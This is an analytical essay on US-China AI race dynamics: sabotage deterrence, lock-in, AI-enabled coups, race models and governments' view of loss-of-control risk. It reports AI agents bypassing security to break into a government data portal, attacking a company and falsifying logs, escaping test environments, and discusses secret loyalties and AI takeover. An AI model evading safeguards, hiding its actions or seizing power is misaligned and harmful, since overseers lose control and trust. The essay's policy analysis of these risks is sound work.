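*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong critique, argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium and predicts miscalculation and conflict instead of stability. Root (2026) reached a different result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a series of formal games for RAND. In these games, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when the two sides play only once.

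Supporters of MAIM want the threat of sabotage to be enough, so that nobody has to carry it out, but in Root's one-shot game both sides sabotage each other. When he adds dangers that grow over time and threaten both players, such as misuse and misalignment, he finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe they share a danger, and a government that thinks only about its rival will be playing the more hostile version of the game.

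Patell and Guest would rather reduce a rival's motive to attack. They want the United States to consider commitments that would deter, hinder or prevent it from using AI to threaten another country's survival. The government could make public promises, so that breaking them would damage its reputation. They doubt that this would be enough by itself, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and the gains from dominance could outweigh any embarrassment. Other options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models' behaviour, and changing the government's procedures for using its most powerful systems.

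These measures could prevent an attack even if they only partly reassured an adversary. An adversary will probably be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is close to having one, and whether Washington would use it for conquest. In another invented example, if the adversary gave each of these an even chance, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. Halving its estimate that Washington would use the advantage for conquest would reduce the total to about 6%, which is below the 8% at which an attack becomes worthwhile in the earlier table's secret sabotage case. The commitments might also need to last only until the adversary expected to catch up.

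Patell and Guest argue that such promises, which Americans might regard as a gift to a rival, are meant to protect the United States from a war that would do it great harm even if it won. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the US government designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead propose preparing the United States to survive a dangerous period regardless of who is ahead in AI. They recommend a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down. If it worked, a rival's progress would be less frightening and a preventive attack less tempting, but the Chinese government could take some of the same preparations as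 a sign that the United States was getting ready to fight.

In September 2026, Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, urged the American government to start planning for possible action against a Chinese AGI project. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted by ludditus in *Look who wants to start another war!*, he wanted agencies to assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including espionage and strikes on data centres. They would also have to decide which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

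Asking what evidence would justify an attack could prevent a reckless one, because officials might discover how little they knew. But this caution is easy for outsiders to miss. The OECD's AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents was headed *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), and Chinese planners could easily read Stokes's report the same way.

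## How much does it matter which kind of government wins?

A government would be unlikely to consider bombing another country's data centres unless it thought that country's victory would be terrible. How bad that victory would be depends partly on what kind of government the country has. This question seldom came up when the race was between labs. OpenAI's founders did worry that the head of DeepMind would become a dictator, but he ran a company that had to obey the law. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei ranks four groups that might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres and, last, AI companies. He puts companies last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very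 suspicious.

Unlike a lab, which would still have a government above it, a state that won the race might have no authority above it. Some writers therefore think losing to a dictatorship could be nearly as bad as an AI disaster, because the dictatorship might never end.

### Could a dictatorship last for ever?

The economist Bryan Caplan considered this possibility in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. In extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

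Caplan concluded that totalitarian regimes are most vulnerable at succession, because the next leader may not share the dictator's zeal. He worried about technology that might solve this problem, and about a world government, which would leave no freer country to put pressure on the regime or show its subjects a better life. In a later Econlib post (2008), he guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

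Caplan also warned that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could lead to something worse. His warning applies to any plan that would leave one coalition supreme, however good its intentions.

AI could be the technology Caplan feared. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who had helped build the 2013 model of rival teams, explain how in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Past regimes depended on people, who grow old, die and change their minds. A regime with AGI could instead give every task necessary for its survival to machines, and it could keep them faithful to its original aims in several ways:

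- It could store a detailed record of those aims in many places and use digital error correction to keep the copies accurate, perhaps for millions of years.
- When a hard question came up, it could start a fresh copy of an AI that had never had a chance to drift from the original aims, and ask it what to do.
- It could put the same question to many slightly different AI systems and follow the majority, which would cancel out random changes in any one of them.

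Rebels and foreign armies could still overthrow the regime unless it already dominated the world, in which case it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival power. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that inventions, which have often upset old powers, would stop coming once people had invented everything important.

Finnveden and his colleagues say that such a regime is feasible, but make no claim about how likely it is. The same methods could also preserve a democracy, or a ban on certain weapons. They would work only if somebody had learned to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given. If nobody had, misaligned AI would probably take power from everyone, including the dictator. So a permanent dictatorship is most plausible in futures where people have solved the technical problem that makes racing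 so dangerous.

People also disagree about how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with human extinction. Finnveden and his colleagues count a very stable institution with badly chosen values as an existential risk, because it could spoil the whole future. But most people who lived under Stalin or Mao survived them, and many would have preferred that life to none. No one could hope to outlive a permanent regime, so the two outcomes look most alike to people who care a great deal about distant generations.

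### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Anyone who fears a lasting dictatorship has a reason to want democracies to build powerful AI first. Aschenbrenner called for a coalition of democracies in June 2024. That October, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* made the best-known proposal of this kind, which he called an "entente strategy".

Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to believe AI would favour democracy or peace. It could help either side in a conflict, and it seemed likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He therefore wanted democracies to gain a clear lead, even if only a temporary one, by securing their supply of chips, building AI quickly and slowing their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer its benefits to a growing number of countries in return for support, as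 the United States had offered peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s. Eventually even the democracies' worst adversaries would do better to give up the contest and accept the same offer.

He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He thought that if democracies were ahead, AI might favour democracy inside other countries too. Better health and education tend to weaken support for authoritarian leaders. Dissidents could also have an AI adviser as skilled as the organisers who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and dictators would be unable to block it.

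By 2026 Amodei was writing more about what would happen if democracies lost. Like Aschenbrenner, he feared that AI would free autocrats from depending on people who might refuse orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he imagines an autocrat with swarms of armed drones, software that reads all the world's electronic messages and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, and personal AI companions that shape each citizen's opinions over years. One country might use such tools to take over the others. Even if several powers kept each other in check, he argues, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with.

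If that last argument is right and a balance of power cannot protect people who live under autocracies, a coalition that wants to protect them would have to keep autocracies from having powerful AI or change their governments. Staying ahead would not be enough. Amodei mentions a stronger version of his view, in which autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably conclude that an American victory would threaten the party's survival, and that belief could lead to a preventive attack.

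Amodei's company takes a somewhat different view. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) calls the word "race" misleading because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest. It argues that a large American lead would make both countries safer, because if Chinese labs were close behind, companies would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also thinks talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead.

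Anthropic also gives a reason to care who wins that doesn't depend on dictatorship. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If Chinese labs are less careful, a Chinese victory would bring a higher risk of disaster as well as a worse government. But these figures mostly measure how well a model resists misuse, and Anthropic competes with the labs it criticises. And in July 2026, agents from OpenAI, an American lab, broke out of a test and attacked another company.

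It is also unclear whether dictatorships are worse at avoiding disasters in general. According to Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book that contains Caplan's chapter, totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. Censorship could hide the first signs of a misaligned AI from China's leaders, but once they saw the danger, they could shut down every lab in the country without waiting for a legislature.

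Amodei's proposals have made some critics fear the coalition more than its opponents. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, first published in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, accuses him of a childlike division of the world into democracies and autocracies. It argues that he makes the conflict he fears more likely by ignoring the security dilemma. Amodei could answer that an authoritarian government with powerful AI would be dangerous even if democracies had done nothing to threaten it. This is convincing only if that government would have built powerful AI anyway.

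The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China. He expects that nobody will know how to control AGI by the time somebody builds it, so the coalition would be racing to create something that obeyed neither side. If a misaligned AI escaped from a lab, it would help little that the lab was in a democracy.

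Amodei's later essays put more weight on what democracies should do at home. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a June essay in which Amodei proposed having outside experts test the most powerful models and giving governments the power to block dangerous ones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that the essay still relies on an alliance of democracies, which would use export controls and supply chains to separate themselves from autocracies. The essay presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny.

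### Dictatorship could begin at home

The case for a democratic victory assumes that the winner would still be a democracy afterwards. Finnveden, together with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, questioned this in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed accomplices, especially soldiers and officials. AI could make them unnecessary:

- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
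- Someone at a lab could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army and the civil service later adopt.
- A few people could have sole access to systems that are far better than any others at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

A race makes each of these easier. Governments in a hurry will put AI into their armed forces before anyone has checked it thoroughly, and secrecy will leave fewer people who could notice a hidden loyalty. A long national lead also means a few people in one country control systems that nobody else can match. Rendall and colleagues similarly object to Aschenbrenner's plan because an American monopoly on superintelligence could give power to dictators inside the United States.

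Amodei shares part of this worry. Democracies have rules against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but these rules work partly because so many people would have to take part in breaking them. He adds that some of these protections are already weakening in some democracies, and others have gaps. American police could probably record every conversation on every street without breaking the Constitution. Nobody could have listened to so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and work out which citizens were loyal.

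He proposes that democracies use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would also have branches of government other than the executive help supervise autonomous weapons, so that a handful of people could not command a drone army by themselves.

These limits are hard to maintain during a race. An AI system that refuses to help with a coup is a useful protection, but a general may see any refusal as a defect, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. A government that believes it is losing to China will be even less willing to accept a model that can refuse orders.

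An attempted coup could also increase the risk of losing control of AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power but could have only a few people supervise them. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves.

Still, a democracy starts with courts, elections and a free press, while the leaders of a one-party state have little need of a coup because they already hold power. A Chinese victory therefore seems more likely than an American one to end in lasting dictatorship, though the risk of a coup in the United States makes the difference smaller.

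### What would a Chinese victory mean?

Anthropic's evidence about China comes mainly from Xinjiang, where the security services have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officials could not have managed alone. Chinese companies have also sold surveillance technology to autocrats elsewhere. This is good evidence of how the Chinese Communist Party would use better AI at home, but weaker evidence of what it would do with the power to dominate other countries, which it has never had. It might impose its system on them, demand obedience only on matters such as Taiwan, or leave distant countries largely alone.

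Forecasts of Chinese politics have a poor record. Few people in 1970 would have predicted Deng's reforms, and Amodei recalls that American policymakers later expected trade to make China more liberal, which did not happen. This record is a reason to doubt confident predictions about how the party would behave decades after a victory, with a technology nobody has yet built.

Chinese officials object to dividing countries into democracies and autocracies. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing announced in October 2023, holds that all countries have an equal right to develop AI whatever their social system. It opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. These statements concern who may build AI and don't answer the charge that the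 party would use it to make its own rule permanent. But they show that Beijing regards a plan like Amodei's as an attempt to keep China down. Other Chinese reactions are more anxious. After the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, an analyst quoted by Anthropic compared his country to someone sharpening swords while the other side sets up a Gatling gun.

How much a Chinese victory would matter also depends on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing is in a nation's interest from the claim that racing is morally right. An American official might fear domination by any foreign state, even a democratic one. The moral claim is harder to establish because it requires an American victory to be much better for the world. A Brazilian or a Kenyan, whose country is not in the race, might prefer the United States to win and still think the difference too small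 to justify a greater risk of extinction.

### How much risk is a victory worth?

An invented example shows how these disagreements affect the decision to race. Suppose a disaster is worth 0 to your country, its own victory 1, and the rival's victory v. In the 2013 model, v would be 1 minus enmity. If your country does not race, the risk of disaster is 10%, and each side wins half of the remaining cases. If it races, the risk of disaster rises to d, and your country wins 80% of the remaining cases.

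Suppose v is 0.5. If your country does not race, a future without disaster is worth 0.75 on average, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 90%, so the expected value is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. If it races, a future without disaster is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average, so the expected value is 0.9 × (1 − d), where d is the risk of disaster. The two values are equal when d is 25%, and racing is a mistake if d is any higher. For any v, the break-even risk is 1 − 0.45(1 + v)/(0.8 + 0.2v).

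The table gives the break-even risk for three values of v and three assumptions about how much racing helps.

| Value of the rival's victory (v) | Racing raises your chance of winning from 50% to 60% | From 50% to 80% | From 50% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as a disaster) | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 25% | 31% |
| 0.9 (nearly as good as your own) | 11% | 13% | 14% |

Under the 80% assumption, someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster should accept a risk of up to 44%, more than four times the risk without a race. Someone who sets v at 0.9 should accept at most 13%. These two people could agree completely about the technology and still give opposite advice because they disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be.

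A negative v means that a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster. This corresponds to an enmity above 1, which the 2013 model set aside. If v is −0.5, the break-even risk is 68%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and his co-authors that officials might think this way. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. Similar thinking about AI could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

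v can account for uncertainty about what a Chinese-led order would be like. Suppose a Chinese victory would be worth 0.1 if it led to a lasting dictatorship over the world and 0.9 if it did not. With a 60% chance of such a dictatorship, v is 0.42 and the break-even risk is 28%, while with a 20% chance, v is 0.74 and the break-even risk is 17%.

The risk of a coup matters most to people who fear dictatorship most. Suppose that if your side races and wins, there is a one-in-five chance that its victory will end in a dictatorship as bad as the rival's, and that without a race there is no such chance. The break-even risk then drops from 44% to 30% for someone with a v of 0, but only from 13% to 11% for someone with a v of 0.9, who doesn't think a rival's victory would be much worse.

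All these figures are for a rival that does not respond. If China answered an American sprint with one of its own, and each side's chance of winning went back to 50%, the break-even risk would be 10% for every value of v. Racing would then be a mistake if it added any risk of disaster, even for someone who considered a Chinese victory as bad as extinction.

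## Do governments see the danger of losing control of AI as lab leaders did?

A government can weigh the risk of disaster against the harm of losing the race only if it believes the risk is real. In the 2013 model of rival teams, every team knows exactly how dangerous its own haste is. That was a fairly natural assumption about lab leaders, many of whom had talked about the danger for years.

### What lab leaders said and did

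In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

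Lab leaders kept building AI despite the danger they saw. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and in July he announced his own AI company. That same month, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

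In 2026 lab leaders acted somewhat more in line with what they said. Altman said AI progress "should be slower", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). Xinhua's *前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026) reports that at the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not met the company's own safety and alignment standards. Giving up a product is better evidence that lab leaders believe in the danger than signing a statement, though by then OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after several embarrassing incidents.

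The lab leaders may not have meant their warnings, but they could also have meant them and raced anyway. In the 2013 model, two teams that understand the risk perfectly can still accept a 50% chance of disaster. Lab leaders may also have taken the risk seriously but underestimated it. People who found an AI company despite thinking AI could kill everyone are probably more confident than most that they can prevent that.

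### What happens if racers underestimate the risk

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider teams that misjudge the danger, but their model is easy to extend. The extension below is an illustration, not a result from their paper. Suppose every team perceives only a fraction k of the true risk. If the winner's safety level is s, the true risk is 1 − s, but the teams think it is k(1 − s). As in the simplest version of the original model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

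1. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, as before. It thinks that a win is worth 1 − k(1 − s), so the cut seems to gain it e × (1 − k(1 − s)) × ε/µ.
2. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The team perceives only kε of this, so the cost seems to be kε/n.
3. In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives s = µ/(en) − (1 − k)/k, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

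The table shows the results for two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1.

| Share of the risk that teams perceive (k) | Safety level (s) | Risk they think they are taking | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 55% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 65% | 93% |
| Two thirds | 0 | 67% | 100% |

Teams that underestimate the danger by a fifth raise the true risk from 50% to 75%, because their error makes precautions look less useful and victory look more valuable. They think the risk is 60%, which is still more than well-informed teams would accept. A government that speaks openly about serious danger may therefore still be underestimating it.

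Misjudgement matters less when the rivals dislike each other less. If e is 0.5, well-informed teams take full precautions, but a k of 0.8 raises the risk from zero to 25%. If e is 0.25, teams take full precautions as long as k is at least 0.5.

The error can do harm even if only one team makes it. If e is 1 and one team has a k of 0.8 while the other sees the risk accurately, the risk is about 59%. The team that misjudges the risk wins 58% of the time because it is less careful, and the other lowers its safety level from 0.50 to 0.46 to keep up.

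### Washington

Nobody can measure k for a government, because officials' private beliefs are mostly hidden. The evidence is what officials say, the documents they issue and the policies they carry out, and in Washington these don't always agree.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined the AI models that the government should watch to include those that could evade human control or oversight through deception. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

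Vance knew the argument. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said he had read the *AI 2027* scenario. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

*Winning the Race*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and proposed research on how to understand and control advanced systems. The stated concern was that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake. Military leaders would have that concern even if AI posed no risk of extinction, but the research could help with both problems.

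Trump has said little about loss of control. On 29 September 2026 he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" suggested something fake, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026). He uses the new term for AI in general, so it is not evidence that he shares the fear of many strategists, who expect superintelligence to be hard to control. In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, but he also said that it had harmful elements and needed careful management (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

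Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more practical. On 20 September, he proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He kept the chip controls out of the discussion. Bessent evidently thinks AI could cause an accident serious enough to alert Beijing about. He has also boasted that China can never get ahead, so he seems to regard accidents as something to manage while the United States keeps its lead.

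American policy deals mainly with misuse. Both the voluntary review of new models and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models addressed what a person might do with a model. The White House Accord, in which companies promise to keep their systems working as intended, comes closer to addressing loss of control, but it is not binding. No federal rule requires a lab to show that it can control its current model before it trains a more capable one.

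### Beijing

Chinese official documents describe loss of control in more detail than recent American ones. The main ones come from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In the first version of its AI safety framework, in September 2024, the committee wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, took that version as a sign of growing concern among China's technical experts and policy advisers.

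The committee went further in September 2026. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), its experts write that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Shulman and Armstrong feared this process in 2011. But the experts also call promoting AI innovation the first priority.

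They also list many other dangers. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, says these include threats to the state's ideology, damage to cultural diversity and supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls. It concludes that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while the Chinese government worries about technology escaping the order of state and society. The framework covers both worries, so this contrast is too simple, but it is a useful warning about translation. When a Chinese official says that AI must be "controllable", he may mean that people must be able to switch it off, or that the party must be able to control what it tells them.

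Senior Chinese leaders' statements about losing control of AI vary. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports, and in November he urged Trump to help keep it there. But in September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six risks from AI, and none of its headings was loss of control. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), Chen puts political security first, because hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours, and cyberattacks second. The other four are leaked secrets, foreign technological monopolies, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, observes that the essay does not mention human extinction.

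The Chinese and American governments both find it easier to see the danger in the other country's AI than in their own. Chen's examples of dangerous AI, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, are American, and he fears what an enemy could do to China with a powerful model that works as intended. American officials similarly concentrate on the missing safeguards in Chinese models.

Some prominent Chinese scientists hold views closer to those of the lab leaders. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI collected these statements because it wants an international halt, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion.

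The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to Chen's ministry, is a more telling source. Its researchers warned of loss of control in a May 2026 essay that the newsletter aisafetychina summarised. Before the September summit, Li Yan, who heads its institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that all of humanity would bear the consequences of a serious accident and that a single country had almost no room for trial and error. She suggested that the two governments notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together.

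Her colleague Liu Chong went into more detail just after the summit. Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that Liu doubted governments could fix clear red lines while the technology was changing so fast. He wanted them to agree first on a common vocabulary, which would mean deciding how much autonomy in an AI is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should make developers slow or stop training. He did not want either country to share its core technology, and he thought this minimal cooperation should continue even if competition worsened.

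Liu's think tank does not make policy, and he also used the occasion to complain about secretive American labs. But his institute is close to the security services, and he was willing to discuss stopping a training run, which his government has so far refused to consider. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes the official position in mid-September. Chinese officials dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering", but in the same week a Foreign Ministry spokesman called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", as PTI reports.

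China's policy is to spread AI through every industry and regulate it along the way. In May 2026 the country's internet regulator and two other government bodies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Officials are also drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an AI safety group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

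The Tribune adds that Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished its rules. Beijing can evidently make companies wait, but that delay affected the public release of products, and the new guidelines concern how agents behave in use. There is no public sign that either Beijing or Washington has ordered a lab to stop training a model because people might lose control of it.

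### What the incidents of 2026 changed

After the summer of 2026, it became harder for officials to dismiss as science fiction the idea that AI could act against its makers' wishes. In June an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when security measures blocked it. According to CCTV News, the agent got around them, broke into a government health data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. Xinhua says the portal belonged to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, while CCTV News names the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. Australian officials say the company did not tell them about the break-in until that month, and they are investigating whether it was illegal.

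In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, VOA reports, tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because it found the more restricted American models less useful. In August, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

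Officials soon changed what they said. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the Chinese internet regulator called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems, a description that fits the Hugging Face case. Three weeks later Bessent made his proposal in Manhattan, and the two governments then agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country was a likely reason to use the channel.

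Triolo also described two missing steps. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on which ones to pass on. Company reporting matters because a government cannot warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. In the Australian case, an American ally apparently waited about three months to hear that an American company's agent had been inside its computers.

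The incidents also gave states reason to fear that losing control of an AI might start a war by accident, a danger lab leaders seldom mentioned. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University worry that one country's AI might attack the other's nuclear command network on its own. Leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the rival government had ordered the attack. Generals are used to planning for such misunderstandings, so they may take the danger seriously even if they think superintelligence is a fantasy.

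But a hotline is for accidents that people can still contain. People could still shut the agents down in all of the incidents, so officials could reasonably treat them as cybersecurity problems and ask for stronger test environments. If AI systems became able to resist shutdown, a telephone call afterwards would be of little use. The incidents probably raised k for the small accidents that governments have now seen, but much less for the large one that lab leaders warned about.

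### Why states might see less, or more

Rivalry is the most obvious reason governments would see less danger than lab leaders did. Vance's answer to Douthat shows how fear of China can cut short a discussion about controlling AI. An official who admits that racing could kill everyone also has to explain why the country is still racing, so it is easier to play down the danger.

Ministers also have less direct contact with the technology. Engineers at a lab can watch a model cheat on a test, while a minister reads a secondhand summary. And ministers have reason to distrust the people who know most about AI, since lab leaders weakened their own case by building what they warned against. When Amodei asks for rules, the White House adviser David Sacks sees a large company trying to shut out small ones, and officials in Beijing can see an American trying to keep China behind.

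Secrecy would make this worse if governments moved the most advanced work into classified projects, where fewer outsiders could question optimistic reports. Armed forces are adopting AI fast in any case. CCTV News relays a CNN report that an American intelligence analyst's chatbot mistook a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material. According to the report, the military had begun preparing to board the ship before an officer rechecked the analysis. The chatbot made an error rather than escaping control, and Chinese state television had a motive to publicise it. But the incident shows that military personnel may rely on an AI system without knowing it.

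Governments also have reasons to see more of the danger than lab leaders did. A company can lose no more than it is worth, however many people its product harms, while a government is responsible for the whole country. Governments also earn no direct profit from releasing a model, but this makes them only slightly more impartial than companies, because they still want the economic growth, tax revenue and weapons.

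Self-preservation may be a stronger motive. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom CCTV News also quotes, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over. His argument should appeal especially to the Chinese Communist Party, which has spent decades trying to keep everything in China under its control. It is less convincing if each government believes that only the other's AI will escape human control.

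## Do the lab model's results hold when two states race?

Governments that understood the danger could still race, as the well-informed teams in the 2013 model do. The model does not show in general whether two states would race more dangerously than several labs, because there are fewer states, but they may dislike each other more.

### Five labs or two states

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to invented cases. In all of them µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 1. The two states have an enmity of 1, meaning that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

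| Racers | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five labs, enmity 0.3 | 33% | 62% | 51% |
| Two states, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

If the labs' enmity is 0.5, the states are safer than the labs in the first two cases and about as dangerous in the third. If it is 0.3, the labs are safer in all three. So a small change in enmity, which is a guess about how much lab leaders mind each other's success, reverses the answer.

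When no racer knows any racer's capability, including its own, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of racers. Two states are therefore more dangerous than five labs if twice the states' enmity exceeds five times the labs'. If the states' enmity is 1, the two races are equally risky when the labs' enmity is 0.4. That level is about 0.38 when each racer knows only its own capability, and about 0.49 when every racer knows all the capabilities.

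Officials who consider a rival's victory worse than an AI disaster have an enmity above 1. The 2013 model excludes this case, but its no-information formula still works. At an enmity of 1.5, the risk for two states is 67%, compared with 60% for five labs at an enmity of 0.5.

States can also affect µ. Stealing a rival's model narrows the gap in capability, which has much the same effect as lowering µ. At an enmity of 1, lowering µ from 1 to 0.5 would raise the states' risk from 50% to 75%. Chip controls might have the opposite effect by keeping the gap wide.

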